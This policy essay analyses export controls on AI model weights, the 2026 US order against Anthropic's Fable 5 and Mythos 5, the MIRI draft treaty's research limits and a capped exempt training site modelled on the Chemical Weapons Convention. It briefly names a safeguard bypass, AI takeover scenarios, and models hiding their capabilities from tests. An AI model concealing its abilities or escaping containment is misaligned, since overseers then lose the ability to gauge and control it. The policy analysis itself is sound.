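The United States tried the custody approach in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and created entry 4E091, which covered the weights of certain models whose developers keep them private. Officials worried that capable models would support hostile governments' military, intelligence and cyber operations, and would help people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction.

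According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the entry covered the numerical parameters of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count included fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) but not data collection.

Even brief further training changes most of a model's weights, so an altered copy would no longer match a file named on a list. A definition based on training history avoids this problem. Under 4E091, the altered copy would still have been covered, because its total training compute included the compute used to train the original.

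The entry excluded published weights and models derived from them, with an exception for further training, according to the National Law Review. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes another exemption, for closed models trained with less compute than the most advanced published model. If someone had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit would have risen to that figure, and every closed model trained with less would have immediately become exempt.

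Exempting closed weights trained with less compute than an open model makes sense if the open model is at least as capable, since there is little benefit in guarding weights weaker than those anyone can download. But models trained with more compute are not always more capable, as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 showed, so an inefficient open model could have exempted a better closed one. In a treaty, the same exemption would let a single developer, perhaps in a country that never joined, shrink the list by releasing an open model.

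Exporters would have needed a license to send listed weights anywhere in the world. Officials would have started from a presumption of approval in some cases and of denial in others, and the rule exempted employees. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, companies based in close allies of the United States could receive weights without a license, except in the countries of greatest concern, if the exporter first made sure they would store the weights in a facility with specified security measures. ArentFox Schiff adds that the control covered some weights produced abroad with American technology.

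The storage condition is probably the part most worth copying. An inspector can't determine how many copies of a model exist, but can check the locks, access logs and staff permissions where the holder says it is stored.

The entry was never tested in practice because, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the requirements would have stifled American innovation. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes that they would have been the first export controls on model weights. The government promised a replacement. When Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* appeared, the bureau had not yet published a formal notice of withdrawal, so 4E091 was still in the regulations, but officials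 had orders not to enforce it.

After that, American controls covered model weights only in limited cases, such as the January 2026 condition on models that Chinese cloud companies train on imported H200s. The government then restricted two models by letter.

### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched off both models for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to sort hundreds of millions of users by citizenship. Its other models stayed available.

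A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

Fable 5 was the version of Mythos with safeguards for general release. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around those safeguards, but wrote that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the technique was to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that this turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not made its own reasoning public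 in comparable detail.

The restriction lasted 18 days. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that exports and transfers of the two models no longer needed a license, including transfers to foreign employees, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day, in a message that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

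The 2025 entry, 4E091, controlled a model's weights, while the June order controlled access to its answers. Under the entry, a company could have kept selling answers from a listed model without exporting the weights. Anthropic's customers never held the weights, so cutting them off stopped misuse by foreign customers but did not make a leak less likely. Banning foreign employees might have reduced the risk of leaks, but it also removed people who maintained the models.

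Nationality is also a poor criterion for a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention controls transfers between countries and makes each government responsible for what happens on its territory, whoever does it. A rule based on citizenship would divide the staff of nearly every AI laboratory.

The order showed how fast a government can list a model. Member states took more than two years to add the Novichoks to a schedule, while Washington restricted Fable 5 in an evening and lifted the restriction before the end of the month. But Washington acted without a published test. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the decision as punishment. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February, after a dispute over contract terms, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk in March.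 A treaty body that could list a model overnight would face the same suspicion each time unless it published its criteria in advance.

Anthropic argued that if the same standard applied to everyone, no company could release a new model, since nobody knows how to build safeguards that never fail. This argument holds even if the company was wrong about Fable 5. A rule for listing products has to specify how much failure it tolerates, or it will cover every product. Anthropic also accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with transparent and technically grounded procedures.

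### Weights that are already public

Both American measures depended on a company that held the weights and could obey an order, but a published model has no single holder. Scher and colleagues estimate that, as of mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, the limit in their draft agreement. Many of these have open weights, and Scher and colleagues think it is not feasible to stop people from using them.

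The draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, on the view that governments could still prevent large modifications to published models. Turning a published model into something much more capable still takes a lot of computing, and the chips that do this work are in buildings where inspectors can count them.

The limit leaves small modifications alone. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of one). Further training of a model with 70 billion weights on ten million tokens would then take:

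6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

One H100 could do that in a little over an hour, and the run would have to be about 2,400 times larger before anyone had to report it. Training on this scale can make a model better at a narrow task or change which requests it refuses, but it is unlikely to give the model a broad new ability. A limit on post-training therefore hinders the growth of open models and does very little to prevent their misuse.

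A treaty could do more before a model's weights are published than after. Members could ban the release of weights for models in the top capability tier, or require developers to submit such models for testing first. Either duty would be one of the most valuable an AI schedule could contain, because it would apply at the last point when the decision to release can still be reversed. But it would bind only members, and a single release by a non-member would make a model available to everyone.

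Governments would at least have some warning before powerful models are free to download. NTIA, the American telecommunications agency, said in a report on open models that the abilities of closed models are good indicators of what open ones may be able to do in future. Officials who test the leading closed models can therefore start preparing for similar open ones, for instance by fixing the software flaws such models would find.

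### Restricted research in the MIRI draft

No export entry for weights would stop somebody from training an equally good model with less computing. Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues deals with this by restricting research itself. It applies to work that would materially advance toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, or that would make the agreement harder to verify. The article names four kinds:

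- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities or dramatically cut the compute it needs;
- ways of training such systems outside monitored facilities, or of getting under the compute limits;
- advances in making AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modeling, stays free as long as it does not advance general abilities.

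A Research Controls division in the agreement's technical body would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to the division's review. They would have to prevent prohibited research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues made this list broad to cover projects that span borders, such as when a company in one country hires someone in another to operate chips in a third.

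The Chemical Weapons Convention has no close equivalent to listing model weights or training methods. Its schedules contain only chemicals, though it forbids members to assist or encourage anyone in prohibited activities, which can include passing on know-how.

The draft's AI Technique Whitelist lists the only techniques developers may use in training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check the training code against the list, and both would have to approve the run in writing before it began. A new technique in the code would be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

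A list of approved training techniques reveals less than a list of forbidden ones. Officials who ban a technique by name have to describe it, and outsiders can learn from the description which ideas are worth trying. Approved techniques are mostly public already, so naming them gives little away. The drawback is that developers cannot use a new technique, however harmless, in monitored runs until officials approve it.

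### Precedents for controlling knowledge

The closest precedent, cited by Scher and colleagues, is the Restricted Data category in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It includes "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing fissionable material and using it for power, except for what officials decide is safe to publish. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because, unlike most government secrets, it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

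Congress had to loosen the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 because a civilian nuclear industry could not develop if private companies could not see any of the restricted data. Nobody has settled whether the Act's "born secret" doctrine, which treats nuclear weapons information as classified from the moment it is created, is constitutional. In 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case as moot after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled.

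The analogy also has a practical weakness. In 1946 nearly everyone who knew how to build an atomic bomb had worked on a secret government project, and anyone else who learned how still needed uranium or plutonium. AI methods come largely from private companies and universities, which have published many of them. A skilled person who learns a new method can test it at small scale on a rented chip.

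Scher and colleagues list several other American precedents. Export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export," which is how the June order reached Anthropic's employees. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid patent applicants to disclose or use their inventions, and officials have issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography. Until 1996, arms-export rules treated cryptography as a defense article. Encryption is now part of every web browser, and cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn quotes on the Fable order, regards the encryption controls of the 1990s as an example of software restrictions that failed.

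Governments have also relied on money and persuasion. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. They could agree partly because they all worried about the risks and few had a commercial product at stake.

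The Wassenaar Arrangement's export lists come closest to an international precedent for listing model weights and training methods. They cover "technology", meaning specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, and they can set tighter limits on know-how than on hardware, as they did for computers. But they exempt information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

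Exemptions for published research make export controls tolerable to universities, but they would leave an AI methods list almost empty. The transformer design, for example, was openly published. A researcher could take any technique off such a list by posting it online, just as an open release would have raised the limit in the US export classification 4E091. If negotiators dropped the exemptions, they would be trying to control published research, which the export regimes chose not to do.

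### The argument for listing methods

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue for it anyway because AI improves through both more computing power and better methods, so limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. They assume that efficiency triples each year, and at that rate even home computers, which they don't want anyone to monitor, would eventually become dangerous. Limits on computing power would therefore eventually fail unless governments also slowed the development of better methods. They also claim that the people able to make such advances are few enough to keep track of, and that the danger outweighs the loss of research.

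The claim about the two sources of progress is sound but may overstate how independent they are. Researchers need chips to find out which ideas work, and some methods can only be shown to work in large runs, so a ban on large runs would already slow the development of new methods, though by how much is uncertain. Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches other than today's neural networks might need far less computing.

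The problem is more urgent for a government that also fears smaller training runs. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, 3,200 H100s can do a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. If training efficiency tripled every year, it would take almost five years before 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could produce an equivalent model in the same time. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, which 32 H100s can do in a year, it would take less than eight months. A government that worries only about the largest runs could therefore start with limits on compute and postpone the question of methods, but MIRI's limit is too low to allow that delay.

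Free expression is the objection with the longest legal history. A ban on publishing and teaching covers mathematics as well as engineering, and in the United States it would probably raise the question that the *Progressive* case left open. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict the publication of nuclear research, that most researchers want to stay within the law, and that officials could begin with funding and publication. These points show that restrictions are possible, but do less to show that they are right. The whitelist offers a better answer because it regulates conduct, limiting which techniques a developer may use in a large run. Someone could still write a paper about an unapproved technique, which makes the whitelist a weaker control, since secret projects could read the paper.

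Detecting forbidden research is harder than detecting a forbidden data center. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where people with the relevant skills work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Interviewing all 70,000 for two hours each year would take 140,000 hours, which is roughly a year's work for only 80 people. Including semiconductor companies, which employ about a million people, would make this much harder.

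Interviews fail when people lie convincingly. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large projects, but concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a different kind of AI unobserved. Scher and colleagues also propose protecting whistleblowers and offering them asylum. This would help most in countries where employees can safely contact a foreign official.

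Their head count also assumes that people do the research. The draft acknowledges that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. Its notes say that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter. Models have improved a great deal since then. If a few engineers can direct thousands of copies of a model to search for better training methods, monitoring the engineers' careers reveals little.

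Heavy monitoring could also spread the knowledge it is meant to contain. Kahn reports that Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, warned that the order against Fable 5 would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home. They would take what they had learned with them, and border controls could not stop it.

### Where the boundary would fall

An earlier version of the draft, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a broader list and no whitelist. It restricted any change to frontier training methods that raised abilities or efficiency, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The table gives one reading of how the two versions would treat five hypothetical projects.

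| Project | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| A way to train general models with 5% less compute | Restricted | Probably not restricted |
| A way to train them with 85% less compute | Restricted | Restricted |
| New research on chess programs that don't use machine learning | Restricted | Not restricted |
| A tumor-detecting model built with existing methods | Not restricted | Not restricted |
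| A way to get better answers from a finished model by combining many attempts | Probably not restricted | Unclear |

The later version leaves much more of the harmless work unrestricted, but it relies on words such as "significantly" and "dramatically", which give a researcher little guidance. Nobody knows in advance whether an experiment will save 5% or 85%. The status of the last project is unclear because the article's list mentions training methods, while the accompanying notes would also restrict better ways of running a finished model.

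Scher and colleagues answer that vague boundaries need an agency to interpret them every day, as the National Nuclear Security Administration does for Restricted Data. Researchers could ask the division for a ruling, and each government would set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. That is a reasonable way to handle honest researchers, but the division would gradually collect the field's most dangerous ideas, and reports would go to a body with both American and Chinese representatives. Nuclear secrecy never required Washington to tell Moscow what its scientists had discovered by accident. Each government would have a strong motive to report late or not at all.

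Restrictions could also hurt research meant to make AI safe, because it overlaps with research that makes AI more capable. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety work and became one of the techniques that made chatbots useful to the public. Article VIII would arguably have restricted this technique, since it greatly increased what people could do with a model. Research on how models reason might likewise reveal how to make them reason better.

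The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, and the earlier version would let members fund research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The class of controlled research could also include useful but risky projects. Whether this is enough matters more for MIRI's plan than for most, because one of its suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions is an alignment field with years of proven success. If officials rejected too many safety projects because they might also improve AI, that condition would take longer to meet, and people would have more time to break the restrictions in secret.

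## A capped allowance for frontier research

A ban on every large training run would also stop some research that safety advocates want, such as finding out what a more capable model can do before somebody builds one in secret. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each member make a small amount of the chemicals it restricts most, because laboratories need some nerve agent to test gas masks and antidotes properly. An AI treaty could likewise allow a limited amount of work above its general training limit.

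### How the chemical allowance works

Part VI of the Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, lets members make, acquire, keep or use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Industrial, agricultural and law enforcement uses don't qualify, although the handbook *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* (2006) includes them among the Convention's permitted purposes. The amounts must also be no larger than the purpose justifies, so a country with a small medical programme can't claim a tonne just because the ceiling allows it.

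The 1-tonne ceiling covers all Schedule 1 chemicals together, so listing a new agent, as members did with the Novichoks, doesn't enlarge the allowance. A member's yearly acquisitions include imports and anything it withdraws from old weapons stocks.

Part VI also limits where production can take place:

| Site | Number per member | Yearly production limit | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
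| Single small-scale facility | One | Within the national 1 tonne | Yes |
| Separate facility for protective work | One | 10 kg | Yes |
| Approved research, medical or pharmaceutical facility | No fixed number | Over 100 g, up to 10 kg each | Yes |
| Research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratory | No fixed number | Under 100 g each | No |

At the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously. These limits let inspectors check the equipment as well as the owner's production records. A government must send the OPCW a technical description, an equipment inventory and diagrams at least 180 days before a new facility opens. Inspectors then use visits and on-site instruments to check that the reported quantities are correct and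 that the total stays within 1 tonne.

The annex gives no reason for the 1-tonne limit, but the drafters probably chose it because it is enough for laboratory work but too little to be of much use to an army. Countries that joined the treaty with chemical weapons declared more than 70,000 tonnes of agent in total. If all 193 members held the full tonne, their combined stock would be less than 0.3% of that. A government that wanted enough nerve agent to fight a war would also need a plant that looked very different from the permitted one.

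One tonne could still kill many people if it were stolen or misused. The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway used a few litres of impure sarin and killed more than a dozen people. The drafters accepted this risk, presumably because they mainly wanted to prevent chemical warfare between states.

### Who would be exempt

An AI version would name one or a few declared sites where developers could exceed the general training limit, for stated purposes and under a cap. No published proposal seems to combine all these features, but several include some of them.

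Scher and colleagues exempt work by purpose. Their Article IV allows supervised training above the limit for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. It does not limit the number, size or location of these runs. In this version, the treaty's technical body grants exemptions without a two-thirds vote, but either the United States or China can veto one.

The draft doesn't provide for a laboratory that continues general frontier research. Scher and colleagues think nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. They mention a globally monitored development project only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

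Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such a project in 2023 and called it the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and member governments would ban that work everywhere else. It would be highly secure and would share the benefits among its members. The proposal resembles the single small-scale facility in allowing one site, but it restricts who does the work much more than how much they do.

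Critics of an exempt consortium argue that if a training limit is low enough to exceed safely, every government with an important project will want an exemption too, and if it isn't, the consortium's work is dangerous whoever runs it. This objection is strong against an uncapped consortium but weaker against a site that goes only a little above the limit, because a run that is too risky for an ordinary company could be acceptable in a guarded facility under constant supervision.

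*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a newer plan for a multinational laboratory, calls for a partnership of "bridge powers", broadly countries other than the United States and China, to build their own frontier models. It cites sovereignty, economic growth and national security as reasons, and puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%. Unlike MAGIC, which would replace the existing frontier developers, the partnership would add another.

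In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose that every company continue "capabilities" research but use a smaller share of its computing for it. This category includes any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. Companies would log everything that runs on their chips, classify each job and, after an independent audit, publish the share of computing that each category uses. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing to 19%, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

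They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any one detail.

A cap set as a share of a company's computing rises as that computing grows, just as the American cap on H200 sales to China rises with domestic sales. A company that cut research from 64% to 15% of its computing, but doubled its total computing every year, would return to its original amount of research computing in about two years.

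The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests identifying which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and encouraging companies to move resources to other work only after they cross a set threshold, rather than limiting research in advance. This would hold back less research if the dangers turn out to be small, but it relies on noticing in time that a company has crossed the threshold.

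Some exemption for safety research seems worth having even in a strict treaty. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a well-managed slowdown with a crude one, in which governments impose harsh compute caps with no exception for safety work. It claims that the difference between those two matters more than the difference between a crude slowdown and none. That is one person's judgment, but a crude cap could plausibly use up years of political goodwill and leave researchers knowing little more about safety than before.

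### What to cap

Computing power suits a yearly allowance for the same reasons that it suits a limit on training runs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also describes it as measurable and concentrated in a few companies. A yearly limit in FLOP would be the closest equivalent to the limit on the amount of Schedule 1 chemicals a member may acquire each year.

A limit on cluster size would work like the limit on reaction vessels. If the site has only enough chips to use up its yearly allowance, its staff can't go far over that allowance by falsifying logs. They would have to bring in more chips, which inspectors could count.

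Limiting the number of models is harder, because a training run saves many unfinished copies and every small adjustment produces a slightly different model. A treaty could count all versions from one large run as a single family and limit how many families the site keeps. The site would then have fewer families to guard, but the limit would not account for how dangerous each one was.

The number of copies running at once may matter more than the number of models. A training limit alone would let a site train one very capable model and then use thousands of copies of it as researchers. The allowance should therefore count inference as well as training.

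Limiting staff would help mainly with security, since fewer people could steal the weights. It would do little to slow research if models did much of the work.

### An illustrative allowance

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP everywhere except one international site, which may have up to 3,200 H100-equivalents and use up to 10^26 FLOP a year for all purposes. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, the site would have to keep every chip busy all year to use its full allowance. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any proposal.

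| Activity | FLOP | Days on the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| One large training run | 5 × 10^25 | 183 |
| Five smaller runs of 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 91 |
| Experiments, tests and running finished models | 2.5 × 10^25 | 91 |

The large run is 50 times the general limit. If training keeps getting three times as efficient each year and the general limit stays fixed, developers elsewhere could legally train an equally capable model after about three and a half years. The site would give governments that much warning of those capabilities, which is a good reason to have one. But if the site's limit also stayed fixed, its models would improve just as quickly, so the allowance would need to shrink along with the general limit.

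The chemical allowance has steps of 1 tonne, 10 kg and 100 g, and the AI allowance could have steps in the same proportions. If the top step were 10^26 FLOP, the lower two would be 10^24 and 10^22. These match the two main limits in the MIRI draft by coincidence, and the draft's limits are per run, whereas the chemical ones are annual. Still, a treaty could use the middle step for approved medical or defensive projects and exempt anything below the lowest one.

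The 3,200 chips would cost about $100 million at the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s. Under the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose, a single company with a million H100-equivalents could use 150,000 of them for capabilities research, about 47 times as much computing as the site in this example. Their cap is meant to slow companies that keep competing, while the plan in this example would stop nearly all of them and keep a small amount of research going.

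The site could also run models at large scale. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight per token, compared with six for training. For a model that uses a trillion weights for every token, 3,200 H100s could in principle produce about 1.6 million tokens per second, enough for 32,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each, though limits on memory speed would reduce that number considerably. A site that spent its last 91 days this way could do a great deal of AI research without starting another large training run.

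### One model can be copied without limit

A member that uses up its tonne of sarin has to make more, and a thief who steals 10 kg gets only that part of the stock. Model weights can be reused and copied, so someone who copies a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the exempt site gets the whole model and can share it with anyone. A limit on how much the site may train therefore does not limit how much harm its models could do.

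The general limits on chips help a little, because a thief needs hardware to run the model. But at one byte per weight, a model with 640 billion weights would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, and the MIRI draft leaves a cluster of that size unmonitored. By the same arithmetic as before, such a cluster could run up to about 250 copies. That is far fewer than the site could run, but it might be enough for a criminal group.

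Containment is the most obvious answer. The site could keep its weights on machines with no internet connection and limit how fast data can leave. At 1 Mbit/s, a 1,280 GB file would take almost four months to send instead of minutes, and the connection could still carry thousands of words per second. Like the limit on reaction vessels, a slow connection makes cheating slow enough for someone to notice. It wouldn't stop an employee from taking the weights out on a portable drive. The model itself could also be the problem, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

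Researchers could train a model, study it for a few months, publish what they learned about its dangers and then delete the weights, which would shorten the time in which someone could steal them. The MIRI draft treats even a broken chip as working until officials certify its destruction, but nobody could convincingly certify that the weights were gone, because someone might have kept a copy. The knowledge of how to train the model would also remain.

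Knowledge of the method could be enough for a secret project. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that during a long pause, more and more companies and countries would acquire the chips and software for a very fast advance. A defector could then gain a large advantage almost at once by using banned techniques, and one secret project might reach superintelligence within a week. That timing is speculative, but if it is even roughly right, a leak of methods from the site could be worse than a leak of weights, and a small FLOP allowance would provide little protection from either.

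**A cap on capability** deals with the problem most directly, since a stolen model can do no more than it could before the theft. The site could train in stages, test after each one, and stop when a model reached an agreed level. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, include a related limit on how capable a model companies may use to automate AI research. They worked out their proposals in less than a week and describe them as tentative. They also argue that slower progress in the United States would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to imitate or steal.

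A capability cap is hard to enforce because abilities can jump between tests, and a model may hide what it can do. It also conflicts with the purpose of the site, because researchers allowed to study only fairly safe models will learn less about dangerous ones. A reasonable compromise would let the site go one step beyond what is legal elsewhere, with a capability cap on the model and an annual FLOP cap. The capability cap would limit the harm from a leak but not eliminate it, and the FLOP cap would limit how fast the staff could reach the next step.

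### Who would control the exempt site

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each country hold up to 1 tonne of agents such as sarin, so Luxembourg may hold as much as the United States. That amount has so little military value that it gives no country power over another. An exempt AI site would be different because its staff would have the most capable legal models in the world and everyone else would have agreed not to catch up.

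AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes where this could lead if the models became smarter than people and did what their owners wanted. A tiny group, or even one person, could control the world's only army of superintelligent systems for some months and could use it to take over the world. The warning is about private companies, but it would also apply to a consortium whose director or host government ignored the other members.

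The plan in *AI 2040* therefore avoids a single site. Dozens of companies around the world would be allowed to catch up with the frontier, all AI research would be public, and the main powers would be able to destroy one another's computing facilities if the deal broke down. This would spread power much more widely, but many more organizations would have dangerous models and methods, which is the situation Forethought worries about. Secrecy protects a single site's methods from theft, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to see whether the site's managers are abusing their position.

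Scher and colleagues answer a similar objection by comparing their agreement with the present course, under which they think perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They suggest that shared control between countries, narrow legal powers and openness could reduce the risk of abuse. The comparison is fair for a halt that exempts nobody, because there would be no superintelligence to control, but it is much less reassuring if an exempt laboratory is trying to build one.

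Similar worries arise when governments slow companies down without creating a special site. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that any measure should avoid putting cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. An allowance for a handful of named companies would almost by definition fail the second test.

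Splitting control would reduce the danger but slow the work somewhat. The members could, for example, require officials from several countries to approve each large run and divide the keys to the weights among them, so that no government could use the model alone. If an exempt site followed the MIRI draft's rule that American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run, Washington and Beijing could each stop the other from misusing the site. Other countries would have no such power and would have to trust the two governments not to make a deal with each other.

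## Adding up compute that has been split

A yearly FLOP allowance, like any limit on training, works only if governments agree on which compute to add together. A developer may train one model in stages, on machines in several cities, starting from another company's model. Each stage can stay under the limit even if the total exceeds it. Chemical companies raise the same problem when they make one chemical in several plants, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) have been settling such cases since 1997.

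### How the chemical rules add up quantities

The CWC's Verification Annex sorts industrial premises by size. A unit is a set of equipment for making a chemical. A plant is a fairly self-contained building or area with one or more units. A plant site is one or more plants under one operational control that share services such as offices and a laboratory. "Facility" can mean any of them, according to a copy of the annex posted by the Federation of American Scientists.

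The declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals apply to plant sites. The treaty text, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, covers sites with "one or more plant(s)" that made, processed or consumed more than the limit. This wording does not make clear whether amounts from several small plants are added together, but Britain does add them. The UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) gives an example with a limit of 100 kg. If three plants on one site expect to make 50, 30 and 45 kg, the total is 125 kg and the company must declare all three. If they expect to make 20, 25 and 15 kg, the total is 60 kg and no declaration is needed.

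Suppose a company has two plants that each make 60 kg a year of amiton, which has the same 100 kg limit. If both plants are on one site, Britain counts 120 kg and the company declares both. If they are on different sites, the company declares neither, because each declaration covers a single site.

The 120 kg would still show up in the country's total. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), governments must report national totals for each Schedule 2 chemical, and the thresholds for those totals apply to the country as a whole. These reports do not name companies or list individual shipments. In Britain, organisations that handle listed chemicals supply the figures, and the UK government tells them that doing so does not by itself make them subject to inspection. For Schedule 1, the national total matters more because it is capped at 1 tonne.

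Under the three-year look-back for Schedule 2, a site that passes the limit in one year remains subject to declaration for the next three. The look-back does not add years together, so a site that uses 0.6 tonnes of thiodiglycol every year never passes the 1-tonne annual limit, although it uses 1.8 tonnes in three years.

For mixtures, only the listed chemical counts. In an OPCW example, a site that consumes 12 tonnes of a 65% solution of a Schedule 2 precursor reports 7.8 tonnes. Members have agreed that mixtures with 30% or less of a Schedule 2 precursor or a Schedule 3 chemical need not be declared. As a result, a site that processes 4 tonnes of a 31% precursor mixture must declare the 1.24 tonnes of precursor it contains, while a site that processes 1,000 tonnes of a 30% mixture need not declare its 300 tonnes.

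The rule for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 is stricter. Mixtures containing 1% or less are exempt from declaration, and those containing between 1% and 10% are exempt only if the yearly amount of the chemical stays below the inspection threshold. A mixture with 20% of a precursor needs no declaration, but a member may not sell it to a country outside the treaty, because only retail goods and mixtures with 10% or less of the precursor are exempt from the ban on such sales.

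Other rules prevent double counting. If a company makes 2 tonnes of a chemical and reworks the batch after it fails a quality check, the *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* tells it to report 2 tonnes, not 4. For processes that recover a chemical and reuse it, *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), counts the first charge plus whatever the operator adds during the year to replace losses. A process that starts with 0.8 tonnes and needs 0.3 tonnes of top-up counts as 1.1 tonnes, however many times it reuses the chemical.

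### Which runs, sites, owners, years and models count as one

A drafter of AI rules has to settle the same questions for compute, and also decide whether a model inherits the compute of the model it came from, which chemists rarely have to consider. The table compares the answers for chemicals with those in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues and in the European Union's AI Act, including guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025.

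| What to add | Chemical rules | MIRI draft | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | A site's output of one chemical | Nothing: each run has its own limit | All work before deployment that is meant to improve the model |
| Sites | Plants on one site, with other sites only in national totals | Chips that share a place, a fast link or a job | Location makes no difference |
| Owners | One operator controls a site | Ownership makes no difference | The company that provides the model |
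| Period | Calendar year | None | None before deployment |
| Models derived from others | Recycled chemicals count once, plus top-ups | New training of a finished model has a lower limit of its own | A large enough change creates a new provider |

A model's compute can be added up from the start of its development, but a total for a company or cloud customer needs a time period, because otherwise every steady user would eventually pass the limit. A calendar year is easy to audit, but it would split a run that continues over New Year between two totals. A rolling twelve-month period avoids that problem and takes only a little more bookkeeping.

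### One model with three totals

Scher and colleagues count only the compute used to optimize a model's weights, which excludes compute used to generate synthetic training data with a model. The EU's rule includes that compute because it covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", as quoted in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

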